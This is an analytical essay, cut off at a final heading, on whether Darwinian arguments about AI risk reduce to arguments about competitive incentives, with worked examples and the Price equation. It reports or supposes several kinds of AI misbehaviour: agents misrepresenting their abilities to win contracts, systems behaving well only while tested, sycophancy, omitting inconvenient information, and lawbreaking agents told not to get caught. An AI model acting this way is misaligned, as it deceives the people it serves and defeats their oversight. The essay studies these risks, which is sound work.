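# Are Darwinian Arguments about AI Risk Really Arguments about Competitive Incentives?

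## What is the Darwinian argument about AI, and what must a restatement preserve?

The Darwinian argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that competition will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms, and that the systems that come to predominate will be dangerous to people. The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical critique of the argument, Boudry and Friederich trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Current debate mostly concerns the version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote for a wide audience.

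AI systems spread because somebody builds, buys or copies them, so one could reply to the Darwinian argument by dropping the biology and describing the builders and buyers. Whether this restatement loses anything depends on what the argument claims.

### Hendrycks's argument in outline

Hendrycks's Darwinian argument combines two claims. The first is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise apply. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Cooperation does evolve in some settings, such as among ants, but he thinks AI development is not such a setting. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He grants that some developers may succeed in building altruistic systems, but replies that others will build less altruistic systems that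 outcompete them.

The paper explains the mechanism with a fictional story. Companies give their AI agents goals along with constraints, which limit what an agent will do for its user. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The looser agent has every option the stricter one has, plus some more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when undetected lawbreaking is an advantage. Companies with less successful designs then copy the more successful ones, and loose constraints become common, even though nobody in the story set out to create a population of lawbreaking agents.

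### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks relies on three conditions formulated by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin to show that "natural selection" is more than a figure of speech here. Variation means that individuals differ in their traits, retention means that later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and differential fitness means that different variants propagate at different rates. Fitness here is the rate at which people, firms or machines copy, deploy or imitate a variant, regardless of which of them does so.

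Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, pointed out that the principles don't require genes. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendelian inheritance. He also observed that they don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

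Hendrycks's non-biological example is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple static pages, while later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers. These features drew more users, and Hendrycks treats each download as an act of propagation. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an advantage in its environment for a time because some websites required it and users could not remove it from their computers. Then it fell behind web technology, gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and lost its users. Microsoft moved on to Edge, which was built on the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome. The example meets all three conditions because browsers differed, each version resembled the last (or a competitor's), and some spread faster than others.

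But every step in that history was also somebody's decision. Users switched because pages would not load, and Microsoft's managers adopted the technology behind Chrome because their own product was losing. The example shows that selection can occur without biology, but not that selection explains anything in this case that the decisions don't.

The conditions are also weak, which limits what can be inferred from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, a population can satisfy them without evolving, for instance when selection holds a mixture of variants at a stable balance. Where a population does change, the conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks argues that once AI systems meet the conditions, the only remaining issue is how intense the selection will be, which depends on how fast systems adapt, how varied they are and how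 hard their makers compete. This seems to overlook which traits are selected for, since intense selection for obedience would quickly produce obedient systems.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

The direction has to come from the other component, the claim about selfishness, and "selfish" has two senses. In the evolutionary sense, a selfish trait tends to increase its bearer's propagation, often at others' expense, with or without any intention. In the everyday sense, a selfish agent pursues its own goals with little regard for others.

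Hendrycks officially uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Another is male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals. Neither animal has to intend to spread its genes. In an appendix he goes further and treats the transmission of information as what matters. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because it shares genes with the hive. By the same reasoning, AI systems that help each other but not humans count as selfish. So does a system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a person.

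This category is very broad. It includes a system that becomes popular by being charming, and may include one that is simply good at its job. But when Hendrycks restates his conclusion, he writes that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. That is a claim about motives, which is much closer to the everyday sense of "selfish", and it doesn't follow from the broad sense alone. Boudry and Friederich make this point with domesticated animals. They argue that talk of "selfish replicators" technically applies to these animals too, but only in an innocuous sense that doesn't imply selfish individuals, since breeders may be selecting for docility. A restatement has to keep the two senses apart. If its conclusion is milder than the original's, one should check whether the original reached the stronger conclusion by changing the meaning of "selfish".

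### The same argument in terms of incentives

A selection account explains a change in a population by the different rates at which its variants spread or disappear. An incentive account explains the same change by what actors want, expect to gain and choose. From here on, "restatement" means rewriting a selection account as an incentive account.

The incentive account needs a few terms from economics. The *Glossary* of CORE Econ's open textbooks defines an incentive as a reward or punishment that influences the benefits and costs of alternative courses of action. A demand curve shows how much of a good buyers would want at each possible price. An externality is a benefit or cost to others that a person does not take into account when acting. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, stresses that these effects fall on people not directly involved in the transaction. Deliberate choice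 means picking among the available options to achieve an objective, such as profit. It need not involve foreseeing the combined result of everyone's choices.

Suppose one of the two companies expects an extra profit of *g*, before any fine, from an agent that will break the law when it can do so undetected. If the chance of detection is *q* and the fine is *f*, a company that cares only about money will prefer that agent whenever *g* is greater than *q* times *f*. The harm to the people the agent defrauds is an externality because the company leaves it out of this comparison.

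We can also describe the same market as a selection process. In an invented example, loosely constrained agents start with a tenth of all deployments and grow in number by 20 percent a round, while the number of stricter agents stays flat. After twelve rounds the loose agents make up about half of the total, whether the 20 percent reflects profit, fashion or agents copying themselves. The incentive account explains the growth rates, from which the selection account derives the change in the population. So far the two look like parts of one explanation rather than rivals.

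In two sentences each, the whole argument then runs as follows.

| Selection account | Incentive account |
|---|---|
| AI systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. | Firms and states expect to gain on their rivals by using AI systems with fewer constraints and less supervision, so they build, buy and copy such systems. |
| Under competition, the variants that spread fastest will tend to be those that further their own propagation at people's expense, so selfish systems will come to predominate. | Much of the harm falls on others, so unless someone changes what these actors stand to gain, their separate choices will add up to a world full of powerful systems that act with little regard for people. |

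*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives both versions in turn, so the right-hand column is not a hostile paraphrase. The paper begins with a corporate race in which businesses that follow rigorous safety procedures are slower and risk losing out. For example, Ford designed and manufactured the Pinto in only 25 months under pressure from imports, and sold it with a gas tank that could explode in a rear collision. The paper then goes on to "re-frame" the pressure to hand work to AI systems as a trend resulting from evolutionary dynamics. It also describes single decisions in both ways. OpenAI changed from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. That is a plain incentive, but the paper cites the change as a case of a company succumbing to evolutionary pressure.

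Hendrycks does not separate artificial selection, in which people pick the traits they want, from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure pick whatever keeps them competitive. He writes that, in this sense, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This makes the selection account much easier to establish. It also means that, as long as people do the picking, it should be possible to explain whatever Hendrycks calls natural selection by someone's incentives.

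### Four tests for a restatement

The question "Does the restatement lose anything?" is too vague to answer, because a description can fall short in several ways. It helps to ask four narrower questions instead.

To preserve the argument's conclusion, the rewritten premises must support every prediction that the original ones do. The obvious step to check is the one from "some variants spread faster" to "selfish variants spread faster." In the incentive account, that step becomes the empirical claim that buyers will prefer less constrained systems.

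A restatement must cover the same cases as the original argument. The case of companies choosing software is easy to restate in terms of incentives. But Hendrycks also expects AI systems to develop their successors, with human intentions soon becoming irrelevant, and it is much less clear whose incentives a restatement of that case would mention. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Maarten Boudry reports a similar division in a recent paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises without human control. An incentive account might cover the breeder scenarios completely and not apply to the ecosystem scenarios at all.

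A restatement should explain the same facts as the Darwinian argument, including why some traits may become common although no customer asked for them. Hendrycks notes that a system that only appears useful can be adopted as readily as one that is useful, and that training on human approval can therefore reward flattery. If flattering systems spread, a good account should explain why they did so among users who wanted honest answers. One possible explanation based on incentives is that users reward what looks helpful and often cannot tell whether it is. It remains an open question whether an explanation of this kind is always available.

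Another test is whether the restatement directs attention to the same dangers and remedies. It differs from the other three because two descriptions could be logically equivalent and still lead readers to worry about different things. A reader of the inequality above will think of raising *q* or *f*, through better enforcement or larger fines. In his conclusion, Hendrycks recommends safety research, withholding rights from AI systems for several decades so that humans keep their influence over which systems spread, and cooperation among corporations and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures." Safety research and cooperation would fit comfortably in a paper on incentives, but the advice about rights comes more naturally to someone thinking about control over reproduction. Failing this test would be a practical loss, and it could matter even if the restatement passed the other three.

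### Two opening positions

On one view, the Darwinian vocabulary adds little but alarm. Much of the material for this view comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he asked why Hendrycks, whom he reported as putting the probability of doom above 80 percent, had offered no formal model. Cowen argued that any model should start from the fact that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. Some buyers may want ruthlessness, but few of us try to hire ruthless employees, so the main question is how much ruthlessness people want in the agents that work for them. He also wanted the model to include contracts that reward an AI system for doing what its user wants, as contracts do with human workers. Those who hold this view suspect that readers find the examples of lions and liver flukes persuasive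 while the premise about demand goes unexamined.

Neither Cowen nor Boudry goes quite that far. Cowen would have accepted a model from evolutionary biology as readily as one from economics. Boudry thinks evolution gets too little attention in debates about AI risk. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, but they deny that selection as such leads to selfishness. In Boudry's words, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

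The opposing view is that selection language helps people see outcomes that no participant intends, which they would otherwise miss. Firms would mostly give harmless reasons for wanting AI, such as lower costs, better products, and a larger share of the market. Hendrycks argues that selfish behavior can emerge without anyone engineering it, and he warns against inferring that dangerous systems could come only from dangerous designers. Elsewhere in the paper he lists choices that add up to results nobody wants, such as fishers who each take as much as they can until the stock collapses. His lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, include a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which people move house unless more than a third of their neighbors belong to their own group. That mild preference is enough to produce a highly segregated city.

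Overfishing and Schelling's model are good examples of unintended outcomes, but they are weak evidence for selection language in particular because both are already explained by incentives. Overfishing is a standard case in economics, and in Schelling's model people move according to their preferences, while nothing reproduces or dies out. To show that selection language adds something, its defenders need a case in which someone could correctly list every actor's aims and options and still not predict the pattern.

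## Does the argument for selfish AI still hold when each premise is about incentives?

Hendrycks presents his Darwinian argument as two broad claims, but the reasoning behind them divides fairly naturally into six premises. Each premise has a counterpart about what buyers and sellers want, and the restated argument works only if these counterparts lead to the same conclusion.

| | Selection version | Incentive version |
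|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ from one another. | Many sellers offer AI agents, and customers adapt them to different uses. |
| 2 | Later designs will resemble earlier ones. | Developers copy what sells, because copying is cheaper than starting again. |
| 3 | Some designs will spread faster than others. | Buyers choose by performance and price. |
| 4 | Competition will erode safety measures. | Restraint is costly, and firms that pay for it lose business to firms that do not. |
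| 5 | Weakly constrained agents will outperform strongly constrained ones. | Some buyers gain from looser constraints. |
| 6 | The mechanisms that sustain altruism among organisms will fail between AI systems and humans. | Law and reputation are too weak to offset that gain. |
| Conclusion | The most influential AI agents will be selfish and will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. | The most widely used AI agents will disregard people whose losses cost the buyer nothing. |

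Premises 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions, so they establish only that the mix of AI systems can change. Premises 4 to 6 have to establish the direction of that change.

### Variety, copying and demand

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect many different AI agents, and most of them are already about demand. He expects people who want an assistant to adapt a general model to their own needs, militaries to want systems for defense, and corporations to want systems that maximize profit. He also tells an optimistic story in which this variety never appears. A single laboratory, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it to everyone at a reasonable price, which removes the motive to build a rival. The character of nearly all AI then depends on the intentions of one group of researchers.

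"Many sellers" is not quite the same as variation, though. Ten sellers could offer almost identical agents, and one seller could let every customer write its own constraints. In Hendrycks's story about lawbreaking agents, the companies that use the agents set the constraints, so an incentive version of the premise that mentioned only sellers would miss this source of variation.

Retention is easier to restate in terms of incentives, and the new version may even improve on the original. Hendrycks points out that developers who train a system from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Boudry and Friederich object that AI innovations pass freely between rival firms and that new designs often arrive in large leaps, whereas in textbook cases of natural selection, organisms inherit from one or two parents and change by small steps. They argue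 that natural selection "loses traction" as the lines of descent become tangled. This makes it hard to explain AI traits by gradual descent, but it doesn't affect the incentive version, because a firm that takes its rival's best idea is doing what premise 2 describes.

Hendrycks more or less states the incentive version of premise 3 himself. He observes that products with more demand propagate further and faster, and mentions the companies that imitated TikTok by pushing addictive short clips onto their own users.

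### The cost of restraint

For premise 4, Hendrycks relies mostly on the history of AI, in which each step improved performance but left developers with less understanding and control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was beating typical human players within two hours and could soon have beaten Deep Blue easily, but its decisions were much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

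Developers in this history chose opaque methods because they performed better, not because anyone wanted opacity. So the history is good evidence that buyers will accept a system nobody understands if it works better. It is weaker evidence that they will accept a dangerous one, since an inscrutable chess program harms no one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, assert a more general trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how well people can control it. If they are right, buyers who pay for usefulness will get less control, whether or not they have thought about the trade-off.

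Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives favor making models safer, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. An article from Human Progress gives these incentives much more weight. It argues that if consumers want safe and accurate AI, companies have a reason to supply it, and that they will rush to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide or entices people to leave their spouses.

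Both of these examples involve harm to the user. I think this explains much of the disagreement, although neither side puts it this way.

Whether restraint loses a firm business depends on whom the restraint protects. A customer will pay for an agent that keeps her own data safe, but she has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to mislead other people on her behalf. Premise 4 of the incentive version is therefore plausible for measures that protect outsiders but doubtful for those that protect the buyer.

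### "Don't get caught"

Premise 5 relies on the comparison between an agent told "never break the law" and one told "don't get caught breaking the law." In one passage, Hendrycks loosens the second instruction further, so that the agent may also risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. That agent is making the earlier comparison between the extra profit and the expected fine, which is easy to quantify.

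Suppose breaking the law would gain the buyer $100,000 a year and the fine is $1,000,000. If the chance of detection is 5 percent a year, the expected fine is $50,000, and the looser agent is worth $50,000 a year more to the buyer than the strict one. If the chance is 15 percent, the expected fine is $150,000, and the looser agent is worth $50,000 a year less. The two agents are worth the same if the chance is 10 percent.

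These figures assume that a company keeps its illegal profits even when the authorities catch it. If it has to give them up as well, the break-even chance falls to about 9 percent. If it keeps them but a conviction also drives away customers worth another $1,000,000, the break-even chance is 5 percent.

Hendrycks expects the looser agent to win because it has more options. But an extra option can hurt an agent even though the agent can always decline it. The agent may misjudge the odds. If it acts on a 5 percent chance of detection when the true figure is 15 percent, the option loses money. Other people may also react to the agent having the option. A bank or supplier might refuse to deal with an agent that would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it, and the strict agent would then win business that the looser one could not. The strict agent gets this advantage only if outsiders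 can tell the two apart.

So the claim that weakly constrained agents "generally" do better is too broad. In Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, his essay for a general audience, Hendrycks writes that companies that resist the trend toward automation "don't stand a chance." He is more careful in the passage on lawbreaking, which the blog Ethical Psychology (2023) reproduced. There he says that most businesses follow the law, and he expects the unscrupulous ones to pull ahead where stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is very lucrative and hard to detect. That narrower claim is the incentive premise, and one could check it industry by industry.

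### From altruism to law and reputation

Premise 6 changes the most when restated in terms of incentives. Hendrycks reviews the main reasons organisms help one another and argues that they would not lead AI systems to help humans. Reciprocity depends on getting something back, either directly or through a good reputation. Once AI systems are far more capable than people, we would have little to offer them, much as ravens have little to offer us. Kin selection favors helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to us, so kin selection would work against us. Group selection favors groups whose members cooperate, but a group of AI systems would probably do better without human members.

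He also doubts that more intelligent systems would automatically be more moral. That would require that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, that they are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them. He is more hopeful that good behavior could be sustained by incentives, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

The Darwinian version concerns whether an AI system has a reason to treat people well. The incentive version concerns whether the company using the system has a reason to make it do so, and the answer can be different. Kinship and group selection no longer matter, because a company's purchasing decisions don't depend on whether its software is related to anyone. Reciprocity still applies, but between the company and its customers, because a seller needs repeat customers even as its product becomes more capable,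 at least while people still control the money. This doesn't protect people who never deal with the company or cannot trace their losses to it. For them, premise 6 becomes the claim that companies are caught too rarely and fined too little.

Supervision by customers may also be weak. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a framework from November 2026, treats the human effort needed to keep AI systems aligned as a public good.

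According to the same 2026 framework, natural selection favors humans who leave that effort to others when everyone shares its benefits equally. An economist would call this free riding and predict the same result without assuming reproduction, since each customer would prefer that somebody else did the testing. Restating this premise in terms of incentives therefore seems to lose nothing.

### The gap in the conclusion

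The incentive premises support a conclusion about outsiders, but Hendrycks's conclusion covers humans in general, including the people and companies that buy AI. A company might want an accountant who cheats the tax authority, but not one who cheats the company. Similarly, a buyer who loosens an AI's "never break the law" rule still has good reason to keep its "never lie to me" rule.

The weaker conclusion is still serious. Everyone is a third party to most transactions in an economy, so agents that are loyal to their owners and indifferent to everyone else could be bad for nearly everyone, including their owners. People without powerful agents of their own would be especially vulnerable. But these would be conflicts among people with powerful tools, whereas Hendrycks pictures AI as an invasive species that makes humanity second-class. To support that picture, the argument needs a reason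 why AI systems would come to disregard the people who choose them.

### Two meanings of natural selection

A defender of the selection version could reply that natural selection is the reason, because it tends to produce selfishness in general. Boudry and Friederich argue that this reply depends on a shift between two meanings of "natural selection." In the minimal sense, natural selection occurs wherever Lewontin's conditions hold, and Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets those conditions.

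The stricter sense draws on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design lead to small changes in success. Populations that score high on all these dimensions are paradigm cases. Slime molds are more marginal because they have no clear divide between generations. Empires are also more marginal because, although they grow at different rates, they do not clearly reproduce.

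The evidence that natural selection breeds selfishness comes largely from paradigm cases such as lions and liver flukes. Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs greatly from these cases, mainly because intelligent agents direct it. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do before they make it.

This charge seems correct, but it only blocks the inference from "AI systems undergo natural selection" to "AI systems will be selfish." It doesn't undermine premise 5, which gives a specific reason for expecting looser agents to do well and doesn't mention animals. Someone who accepts the charge can still think that agents willing to break the law will spread, but they can't appeal to lions to show that those agents will also turn on their owners.

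Boudry and Friederich's example of domestication shows how selection can have the opposite effect. If breeders make docility the test of fitness, a tournament in which only the "fittest" survive will produce docile animals. Their paper cites humans and their livestock making up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals as evidence of human dominance, but the figure also suggests how far an animal can spread by being useful to people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies similar reasoning to current AI. It argues that AI systems tend to be submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering because people select them for usefulness.

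### Would competition spoil the breeding?

The obvious reply is that a company in a race has less freedom than a dog breeder. Hendrycks argues this in an appendix on artificial selection, repeating that more selfish agents could outcompete the ones people had bred to be unselfish.

Boudry and Friederich answer by comparing AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which also carry serious risks. They argue that even ruthless market competition differs from blind selection and need not produce the dispositions that blind selection tends to produce.

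But the two industries have different incentives. A crash kills an airline's own passengers and destroys its own aircraft, so the airline has a strong reason to prevent crashes even without a regulator. A nuclear accident can harm neighbors who never bought electricity from the plant, so the owner has less reason to be careful unless the law makes it pay for that harm. Aviation therefore supports the view that markets can protect buyers, and nuclear energy supports the view that governments can protect everyone else, perhaps to excess. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames misplaced precaution about nuclear power for billions of tons of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. If he is right, competition did not erode safety in that industry, but we can infer little from this about an industry with weak regulators.

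Even the lesson from aviation has a limit. Airlines know that passengers hear about crashes. Buyers of the Ford Pinto were also at risk from their own purchase, but they could not tell when they bought the car that its gas tank was dangerous.

### Traits that buyers cannot detect

Hidden defects like this are the most promising way to close the gap. If buyers cannot detect that a system works against them, their preference for loyal systems will not stop the disloyal one from spreading. Hendrycks suggests that systems trained on human approval may learn to leave out important but inconvenient information. Customers who don't know that information is missing won't complain about it.

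Some experimental evidence supports this possibility. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on how they had done. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The buyer is the victim that the incentive argument was missing. However, the study involved agents revising themselves rather than some agents replacing others.

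Boudry denies that language models deceive people in any self-serving sense. In his view, a deployed model has no stake in the outcome because its propagation does not depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. This may be true of a single conversation, but it is less convincing for a line of products. If customers renew their contracts for systems that impress them, developers will keep the training methods that produced those systems, including any methods that make systems misleading. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a stake in the outcome.

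The argument then depends on how well people can test what they are buying. Müller and colleagues argue that even AI breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails at random once in 10,000 uses has about a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. It would then fail about 100 times in its next million uses.

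Boudry largely concedes the point about testing. He and Friederich had already accepted that AI may return engineering to an older tradition, in which people select what works without fully understanding it. He replies that dog breeders did this for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. But a dog cannot recognize a breeder's test and behave well until it is over. Hendrycks relies on this difference in his appendix to argue that selection against selfish behavior has limited power over agents that are aware of their context and able to adapt their behavior.

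In the appendix, Hendrycks also points out that people may come to depend on some agents too heavily to remove them. Economists call these switching costs. The incentive version has to include what sellers want as well as what buyers want, because no customer wants to be trapped, but a seller can charge more to a customer who cannot leave. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly integrated into daily operations. He expects the second to last longer, and a seller would have good reason to build it.

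The appendix assumes that an agent has some selfish traits and argues that they would be hard to remove, but it does not explain where those traits come from. The incentive version of the argument needs a separate source for them, such as a seller's interest in keeping customers dependent, a side effect of training, or rewards for looking good.

### What a formal model would need

Cowen asked for a formal model that starts from what buyers want, and there has been some formal work since. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own descendants, so changes are strongly directed rather than random like DNA mutations. Cowen was asking about an earlier stage of the argument, when customers are still choosing products.

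A small extension of the lawbreaking example might bring it closer to the model Cowen requested. Let *n* be the buyer's yearly gain from a looser agent after subtracting expected fines. Let *h* be the expected yearly loss to the buyer because the agent also disregards the buyer's interests, and let *s* be the share of that loss the buyer can foresee. The buyer adopts the agent if *n* is greater than *s* times *h*, but benefits only if *n* is greater than *h*. When *n* falls between *s* times *h* and *h*, the buyer adopts an agent that makes them worse off.

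With a 5 percent chance of detection, *n* was $50,000. If *h* is $80,000, a buyer who foresees more than 62.5 percent of the loss will turn the agent down, but one who foresees only half of it will adopt the agent and lose $30,000 a year on average.

How long this lasts depends on the form the loss takes. If $80,000 goes missing every year, the buyer will probably notice when the accounts come in. But the same average loss could come from a 5 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $1.6 million. About 77 percent of buyers would go five years without one. Most users would recommend the agent, and a rival that had refused it would look overcautious. Hidden traits can therefore extend the incentive argument to harms that are rare or hard to trace, but probably not to routine disobedience. This conclusion is narrower than Hendrycks's, though it could include the worst outcomes he has in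 mind.

Cowen also wanted the model to include contracts. A warranty that made the seller pay for disasters would help a great deal, because the seller would have to fix the fault or charge for the risk. It would help less if the seller could not detect the fault either, or if the damage exceeded the seller's assets.

Cowen's observation that few of us try to hire ruthless employees offers limited reassurance, because buyers can ask for results without asking about methods. Hendrycks imagines people giving an agent open-ended commands such as "find new ways to make money" without knowing exactly how it carries them out. A manager who would never knowingly hire a crook might still keep using the agent with the best results. Cowen was right that the original argument lacked a premise about demand, but we can't settle what that premise should be just from what people say they want in an employee.

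### Danger without selfishness

The argument may not need selfish AI at all. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao defend this position in *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026). As the title indicates, they think evolving AI is dangerous for some reason other than selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues list them with Hendrycks among those who warn that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

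The argument would be easier to restate in terms of incentives if it dropped the claim that AI agents will be selfish. It would then only have to show that something buyers want brings harm with it, rather than that buyers want, or fail to notice, an agent that pursues its own ends. Pilgrim and colleagues produced a simple case in a simulated market, where charging agents for the length of their output led to a population that mostly gave wrong answers. Once AI systems control their own copying, though, there may be no buyers whose wants could explain the outcome.

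Sycophancy is a more troubling case because the buyer may like the harmful trait itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says the main danger of submissive AI is that it tends to reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions, and links chatbots' encouragement to cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says is nearly the opposite of selfish in the everyday sense, but it could still spread quickly because the people it harms may be the ones who most enjoy using it.

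## Does the Price equation favor one description over the other?

Hendrycks's case for extending Darwinism to software is partly mathematical. He relies on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and points out that it does not refer to genes or organisms. But the equation does not identify selection as the real cause of a change, as a small example shows. If it did, restating the argument in terms of incentives would leave something out.

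George Price published his equation in 1970. As Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020), it compares two collections of things and splits the difference between their averages into two parts. The collections are usually the parents and offspring in a population, but they could equally be last year's and this year's AI deployments.

### Deriving the equation

Take a market with several designs of AI agent. Each design has a share of all deployments, *p*, and a score, *z*, for how tightly its constraints bind it. A year later the share is *p′* and the score is *z′*. The average score is the sum, over all designs, of share times score, so the average changes by

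Δz̄ = Σ *p′z′* − Σ *pz*

Subtracting and adding Σ *p′z* turns this into

Δz̄ = Σ (*p′* − *p*)*z* + Σ *p′*(*z′* − *z*)

The first sum is the effect of the change in shares, using the old scores, and the second is the effect of the change in scores, using the new shares.

A design's relative fitness, *w*, is *p′* divided by *p*, which is the same as its own growth divided by the growth of the whole market. The average of *w*, weighted by the old shares, is always 1. The first sum therefore equals the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. Statisticians call this quantity the covariance of *w* and *z*, and it is positive when designs with higher scores tend to grow faster. With E for an average over the old shares and Δ*z* for *z′* − *z*, the result is Price's equation:

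Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

In the Price equation, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the fitness-weighted average change within lineages. Biologists usually call the first term selection and the second transmission.

The derivation of the Price equation uses only algebra. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces it to the rule for splitting the change in a product into two parts, and finds the same step in a standard method of labor economics. That method divides a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in what each group earns for the same education. Economists often use it to look for discrimination, and using it doesn't imply that wages undergo natural selection.

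### The same fall with different histories

Suppose strict designs score 8, loose designs score 4, and each kind has half the market, so the average score is 6. In every row of this table, the average falls to 5.6.

| What happens | Covariance term | Change within lineages |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Loose designs grow by a factor of 1.5 and strict ones by 1.0. | −0.4 | 0 |
| (b) Shares stay equal, but developers rewrite the strict designs from 8 to 7.2. | 0 | −0.4 |
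| (c) Firms holding a fifth of the strict deployments switch to loose designs, and we count designs. | −0.4 | 0 |
| (c) The same firms switch, and we count firms. | 0 | −0.4 |

In case (a) the market grows by a factor of 1.25, so relative fitness is 1.2 for loose designs and 0.8 for strict ones. The average of *w* times *z* is half of 0.8 × 8 plus half of 1.2 × 4, or 5.6. Subtracting the old average of 6 leaves −0.4. The designs themselves haven't changed, so the second term is zero and all the fall counts as selection.

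But this calculation does not explain the growth. The covariance term would be the same whether purchasing managers compared the two products and ordered the more profitable one or agents copied themselves.

In case (b) every design has a relative fitness of 1, and half the market drops by 0.8 points. No design has spread at another's expense, so selection among these designs cannot explain the fall. Incentives may well explain it, because developers could have loosened the strict designs to please their customers. But developers could also have loosened them by accident while retraining them for speed. It would therefore be a mistake to match the first term with selection and the second with incentives, since either term can include both intended and unintended changes.

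In case (c), five of ten equal-sized firms use strict designs and five use loose ones, and then one strict firm switches to a loose design. If we count designs, the strict share falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the calculation is the same as in case (a). If we count firms, the covariance is zero because no firm has grown or shrunk, but the average score still falls by 0.4 because one firm's score has dropped by 4 points. The same purchase, made with the same motive, is therefore selection if we count designs and an internal change if we count firms.

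Gardner calls the thing we count the unit of selection. An analyst has to specify it along with the population, the trait and the measure of fitness, and the equation is correct whether we count firms or AI designs. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, describes a similar choice for songs. We can count singers, who inherit songs from one another, or performances, in which case people are the environment where songs compete and their tastes supply the selection pressure. Likewise, if we count AI designs, firms become the environment where the designs compete. Selection language may appeal partly because it draws attention to the AI systems rather than their buyers, but the buyers make the same decisions under either description.

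### A trend does not reveal its source

Nettle also simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones, and tracked how complex their songs were. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simpler songs. In the second, they picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred singers with complex songs but simplified what they heard so much that average complexity still fell. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, though selection favored simplicity in the first version, was absent from the second and favored complexity in the third.

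The AI market could behave like the last simulation. Suppose customers prefer strict designs, so those grow by a factor of 1.5 and loose ones by a factor of 1.0. But developers loosen the strict designs from 8 to about 6.67 because constraints are expensive to maintain. The covariance term is now +0.4, the second term is −0.8, and the average again falls to 5.6. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that customers prefer loose designs.

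Hendrycks's history of AI, in which systems became more capable and harder to understand, is a trend of this kind. The trend alone does not show whether harder-to-understand systems won customers from simpler ones or whether every developer changed its own methods. Evidence from culture suggests the second possibility deserves attention. Nettle describes experiments in which each person passes a story or a set of words to just one other person, so no version can have more descendants than another. Patterns such as grammatical regularity still emerge within a few rounds.

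### From covariance to cause

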